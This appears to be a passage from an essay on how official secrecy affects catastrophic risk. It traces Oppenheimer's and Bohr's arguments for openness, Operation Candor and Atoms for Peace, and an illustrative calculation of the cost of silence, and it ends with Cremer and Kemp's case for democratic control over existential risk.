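He thought secrecy affected the public differently. Responsible people won't give an opinion on a subject if they believe somebody else knows the truth and they don't. Secrecy therefore silences the most careful citizens first and leaves the debate to people who don't mind being wrong.

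Oppenheimer accepted that some secrets were worth keeping, including important ones about atomic energy. But he wanted the government to publish what its weapons could do, roughly how many it had, how this would change over the next few years, and how strong it thought the Soviet Union was. Most of this information describes the danger rather than how to create it. A weapons count has some military use, though, because it would help an enemy planning a surprise attack estimate how many weapons might survive.

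He told people who worried about helping the enemy that Soviet analysts could already work out the basic figures from American publications, though private citizens did not. He also thought it "very dangerous" for the enemy not to know these figures, presumably because a government that underestimates its rival might start a war it would otherwise avoid.

Officials also feared that Americans who knew the facts would despair or demand a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer replied that a country that refused to look the tiger in the eye might back into it. Later research on frightening messages mostly supports him about despair. Preventive war was a more serious worry, since Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had publicly called for one in 1950. Someone who learned that the Soviet arsenal was small but growing fast could conclude that the United States should attack immediately,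 and Oppenheimer offered no evidence that most people would reject this idea.

### Bohr's open world

Oppenheimer wanted the American government to be open with its own citizens and allies, while the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted rival governments to be open with one another. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) called for an "open world" in which every country would know about the others' industry and military preparations.

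Bohr's argument starts with two rivals who can't see into each other's laboratories. Each builds weapons in secret for fear of falling behind, and each distrusts the other for its secrecy. Neither can trust an agreement to stop without checking it, and checking requires the openness they have refused. Bohr thought the countries leading in the technology could break this circle by offering full openness on condition that others did the same. He expected the offer to help even if the Soviet Union refused, since a refusal would suggest that it had no confidence in its own cause.

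Bohr had been making this case in private for six years. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, joined the British and American bomb project, and spoke at length with President Roosevelt in August 1944. Bohr urged an approach to the wartime allies before the bomb was ready, and later warned that a delayed offer could look like coercion. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing. The secrecy kept most members of Congress from learning about the bomb, but Soviet spies had already told Moscow.

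In a letter to the United Nations dated 9 June 1950, Bohr wrote that he had been reluctant to speak publicly while its negotiations on atomic energy might still succeed. North Korea invaded the South sixteen days later, and governments paid the letter little attention.

The best evidence for his idea came in the 1980s. At the Open World Conference (2025), which marked the letter's 75th anniversary, the physicist Frank von Hippel described how Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser on nuclear arms control, opened parts of the Soviet weapons programme to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. In 1986, American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. Von Hippel credits these visits and experiments with helping to end the arms race. But Gorbachev already wanted to end it, so they are evidence that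 openness can make a willing government's promises believable, but not that it would have worked on Stalin.

In a 1964 passage quoted by the nuclear history blogger johnw, Oppenheimer recalled Bohr's view that, in principle, anything that might threaten the world's security would have to be open to the world. This principle is too strong for some modern dangers. Bohr was thinking of bombs, whose ingredients come from huge plants that inspectors can find, and he noted that this would make control easier. But a small group could misuse the genome of a deadly virus without building anything an inspector would notice.

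### From Operation Candor to Atoms for Peace

Oppenheimer's essay grew out of a secret report. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel on disarmament, which chose Oppenheimer as its chairman. The other members included Vannevar Bush, who had organised American military research during the war, and Allen Dulles, the next head of the CIA. The panel delivered *Armaments and American Policy* in January 1953, as President Eisenhower took office.

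johnw, in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, quotes its main points. The panel wanted the government to tell the public that the Soviet Union might have a thousand bombs within a few years, and five thousand a few years after that. Both sides would then have enough to do terrible damage, whoever had more. The panel expected a "strange stability", which would last only as long as leaders decided against using the weapons "not once but every time". It recommended the same frankness towards members of Congress and responsible officials, who apparently needed it as much as the public did. The government kept the report itself secret until the 1980s.

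Eisenhower liked the idea of candour, but his advisers wanted to use it for a different purpose. The historian Ira Chernus traces this change through National Security Council files in *Candor And Korea*. The panel had already suggested that informed citizens would accept higher taxes. A committee of the council then recommended candour as a way to "secure support of the American people for necessary governmental actions". It also wanted official information to stress that the atomic bomb "differs only in degree from other weapons". In March of that year, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had agreed that the taboo on using the bomb would somehow have to end.

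The plan became Operation Candor. *Operation Candor*, a press report of August 1953, described it as a series of speeches by the president, his cabinet and other senior officials. James Lambie, who headed the project, told Eisenhower's chief of staff that "Candidness is a mere tool" and that the operation was largely meant to inspire people. According to Chernus, the administration had meanwhile decided against any serious proposal on disarmament.

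Eisenhower complained that the drafts offered only a Soviet attack and an American counterattack, or "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end", according to *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*. He didn't want to "scare the country to death". Some of his officials also resisted. That September the columnist Stewart Alsop reported their fear that talking frankly about Soviet strength could create political difficulties or undermine public confidence, according to a summary by the Eisenhower Foundation.

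The speech that finally emerged was "Atoms for Peace", which Eisenhower gave to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that countries contribute nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use, an idea that led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) calls the speech a risky balancing act between secrecy and transparency. Compared with what Oppenheimer had asked for, it contained more secrecy:

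| What Oppenheimer wanted published | What Eisenhower said |
|---|---|
| The power and effects of the weapons | Atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and hydrogen bombs equalled millions of tons of TNT |
| Roughly how many there were | No number, but their explosive power was many times that of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War |
| How this would change in the next few years | The stockpile was growing daily |
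| An estimate of Soviet strength | The Soviet Union had tested several devices, at least one of them involving thermonuclear reactions |

People could learn from these facts that the danger was enormous, but not how fast it was growing or how the two sides compared. The United States did not publish a full history of its stockpile until 2010. Eisenhower also did not mention radioactive fallout. Most people first heard of it in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Atomic Energy Commission published its own account of the fallout from that test eleven months later.

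Oppenheimer lost his own access to the facts two weeks after the speech, when the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told him that his security clearance was suspended. The commission revoked it in June 1954. The charges mainly concerned his old links with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Strauss had also disliked the campaign for candour, but nobody can tell how much that mattered. Other scientists with clearances could see that they might lose them if they annoyed powerful officials.

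### The argument in four premises

Oppenheimer and Bohr did not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but its general form has four premises:

1. Reducing the risk requires action by people outside the circle that holds the facts.
2. Those people will act only if they know about the danger.
3. Suppression keeps them from knowing.
4. Disclosure would not add as much risk as it removes.

If all four are true, suppression leaves the risk higher than it needs to be. Each has a serious objection.

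Officials have sometimes reduced the danger of nuclear war in private, which is evidence against the claim that outsiders must be involved. In October 1962 President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which made it easier for the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to withdraw his from Cuba. Kennedy's domestic critics and NATO allies might have prevented the deal if they had known.

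Private action works less well when insiders have reasons to resist change. In 1974 engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons, warned that some warheads carried by bombers might detonate in a fire or crash. Eric Schlosser describes in *Command and Control* (2013) how the Air Force resisted changes for years. It did not remove one of the most worrying weapons, a short-range missile, from bombers on alert until June 1990, after sixteen years of internal warnings and soon after *The Washington Post* reported the problem. The heads of the weapons laboratories and members of Congress were also pressing for action, so the newspaper was not solely responsible for the change.

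The first premise is therefore true of only some risks. It is most plausible when the insiders would lose money, status or a programme they believe in if the danger were reduced.

The usual objection to the second premise is that people who know about a danger may demand the wrong remedy. Viewers of *The War Game* might have called for more spending on civil defence, which ministers privately thought could do little. Operation Candor is a stronger example because officials planned to use facts about the arms race to win support for more arms.

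In 1957, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik and leaks from a secret American report convinced many people that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only a few such missiles. The United States still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Defenders of openness can reply that the public had heard only the alarming part of a secret. Eisenhower doubted the missile gap partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he couldn't cite them without admitting to the flights. This reply is only partly convincing, because official forecasts of Soviet missiles were also too high for several years, and publishing them would have increased public alarm.

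Public pressure worked better against nuclear testing. After the accident at Bikini, scientists outside the government measured fallout themselves, and researchers in St Louis found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Years of protest preceded the 1963 treaty that ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, though Kennedy and Khrushchev had other reasons to sign, including their fright over the Cuban missile crisis. The tests then moved underground and the arsenals kept growing, so the campaign did more to reduce fallout than to prevent war. Fallout gave people a specific harm to object to and an obvious remedy to ask for, which a general warning about nuclear war does not.

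Critics of the third premise point out that the public often had the facts and ignored them. Hersey described radiation sickness to a mass audience in 1946, and anyone who read *Peace News* in 1962 could learn how close a bomb had come to exploding over North Carolina. Oppenheimer seems to contradict himself on this, because if Soviet analysts could assemble the truth from American newspapers, American citizens could too.

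He answered that the newspapers mixed truth with rumour and error. A foreign intelligence service will pay people to sort the truth from the rest, but an ordinary reader won't. An official statement tells readers which claims they can rely on. Suppression can therefore keep people from knowing something they have already seen in print, because nobody with access to the evidence will confirm it. In the experiment with Chinese students, free access to news similarly did little by itself.

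This defends the premise only for facts that still need official confirmation, such as the size of an arsenal or the number of false alarms. Americans who still ignored nuclear accidents after the Pentagon published its list of them in 1981 could not blame secrecy.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because a warning about a dangerous technology can persuade someone to build it first. Oppenheimer acknowledged that fear of a German bomb had driven the American project, but Germany never came close to building one. Worries about what Google might do with advanced AI helped lead to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, which added a competitor to the race.

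Bohr's argument is one reply. The Americans were afraid partly because they could not see how little Germany had achieved, and more openness might have calmed them. But by late 1944 American investigators had found good evidence that there was no German bomb, and the Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat left when he heard the news, and almost nobody followed him. By then thousands of people were working on the bomb and the government had found another use for it, so information that might have stopped the race at the start had little effect.

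### What ten years of silence might cost

An invented example can show how these premises fit together. None of the numbers below is an estimate of a real risk.

Suppose a technology has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a safety measure would cut this to 0.2%. Over ten years without the measure, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%. With the measure, it is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2.0%. Delaying the measure by ten years therefore adds about 2.9 percentage points to the risk.

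Only part of that can be attributed to silence, because disclosure might not have brought the measure about. If disclosure had a 10% chance of bringing it about, ten years of silence adds 10% of 2.9, or about 0.29 percentage points, to the risk. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on Earth, that is about 23 million expected deaths.

In general, if *r* is the yearly risk without the measure, *m* the yearly risk with it, *T* the number of years and *p* the chance that disclosure brings the measure about, the cost of silence is *p* × [(1 − *m*)^*T* − (1 − *r*)^*T*]. Disclosure reduces the total risk if it adds less than this amount. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were:

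| Input | Values tried | Cost of silence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that disclosure brings the measure about | 1% to 50% | 0.03 to 1.45 |
| Yearly risk with the measure | 0.4% to 0.1% | 0.10 to 0.39 |
| Length of the delay | 5 to 20 years | 0.15 to 0.56 |

Estimates of the expected harm from suppression depend most on the chance that disclosure would lead to action, because almost any value for that chance is plausible. Two people who put it at 1% and 50% will reach estimates that differ fiftyfold, even if they agree about everything else.

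Disclosure is then justified if this chance is high enough to offset the risk that disclosure adds. If publishing the information adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, it needs at least a 0.34% chance of bringing about the safety measure. If it adds 1 point, it needs at least a 34% chance. If it adds 3 points, even certain success would not justify it. A record of accidents probably belongs near the low end of this scale and a recipe for a pandemic virus near the high end, so the same calculation can support publishing the first and withholding the second.

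The objections to the premises also change the estimate. If officials had a 4% chance of adopting the measure in private, disclosure would raise the chance of adoption by only 6 percentage points, and it would reduce the ten-year risk by 0.17 percentage points instead of 0.29. Disclosure might also have a 5% chance of provoking an arms build-up that raised the yearly risk to 0.8%. That would add about 0.14 percentage points over ten years and cancel roughly half of the original benefit.

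Nobody can measure most of these quantities for nuclear war or AI, so the calculation is useful mainly for finding where people disagree. People who seem to be arguing about whether the public has a right to know may disagree about whether the public would act on the information.

### Cause, aggravating factor or symptom

People who call suppression a threat to humanity can mean that it could cause a catastrophe directly, that it makes other dangers worse, or that it is a sign that institutions handle danger badly. Each claim needs different evidence and suggests a different remedy.

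Suppression would be a direct cause if leaders started a war because of something the other side had hidden from them. The Cuban Missile Crisis came close to this. Kennedy's military advisers urged him to attack Cuba and then invade it, not knowing that Soviet forces there had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against the invaders. Robert McNamara learned of them only in the 1990s. An invasion might well have led to nuclear war, and the secrecy would have been one of the main reasons. This fits Oppenheimer's view that an enemy's ignorance can be dangerous. But secrecy could have led to nuclear war only because both countries already had nuclear weapons and were in a dispute, and such cases seem to be rare.

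There is much more evidence that suppression makes other dangers worse. When Chinese officials hid SARS, they gave the virus time to spread. Some AI safety researchers describe impaired discussion in a similar way. They distinguish the event that would kill everyone, such as the release of an AI system that nobody can control, from social conditions that make the event more likely. These conditions include competition between developers and communication too poor for researchers and institutions to assess the danger together.

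Suppression is only one way discussion can be impaired. Too many false alarms can make people stop listening, and a subject can become so tied to one political party that its opponents dismiss it. People may also associate the danger with science fiction. Researchers who worry about information hazards may stop sharing work that would help others make AI safer. Publishing more warnings would help with some of these problems and worsen others. For example, a field with too many false alarms needs better evidence, and louder warnings could do further harm.

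Suppression may also be a symptom of a lack of accountability, which lets a government both take large risks and hide them. In that case, releasing the information would reduce the risk only if it also changed who makes the decisions. Americans have known for decades that their president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and the president still has that power.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the threat of nuclear war served to justify both this arrangement and secrecy, and that the secrecy weakened democratic control of the military while doing little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They call the general pattern, in which governments respond to a threat by using emergency powers to strengthen and conceal their authority, the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where the executive had more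 emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the additional deaths, because governments with weak institutions may both claim more powers and cope worse with disasters.

The Stomp Reflex is awkward for people who campaign against existential risks. They want the public to take the danger seriously, but the more frightening it seems, the easier it is for officials to justify secrecy and surveillance. Fear of nuclear weapons was the original reason for the Atomic Energy Act. A government that became convinced AI might kill everyone could classify much of the research, including the parts outsiders need to judge whether the government is right.

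Cremer and Kemp want democratic control over the study of existential risks and the response to them. They argue that humanity's survival concerns everyone, so a small group should not decide which risks to accept. They also think that a diverse group makes fewer mistakes than a uniform group of experts, and that citizens would block extreme proposals, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a slightly better chance of a glorious future. They write that voters who know a catastrophic risk could affect them are unlikely to tolerate it.

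That last claim is too optimistic. Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but very few call it the country's most important problem. Voters have also rewarded politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation. Citizens don't always restrain their leaders, either. In an experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

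The claim about diverse groups is more plausible, but it depends on members having relevant information and being willing to say what they think. When Cremer and Kemp released an earlier version of their paper in 2021, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had privately warned them that they could lose funding if they criticised the field's leading figures. If so, even people who study human extinction have had reasons to censor themselves.

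Democratic control does not require publishing everything. A citizens' assembly could decide whether laboratories should be allowed to make bird flu more contagious without seeing a list of mutations. It would need to know how often viruses escape from laboratories, what the research has achieved and who would be liable for an accident.
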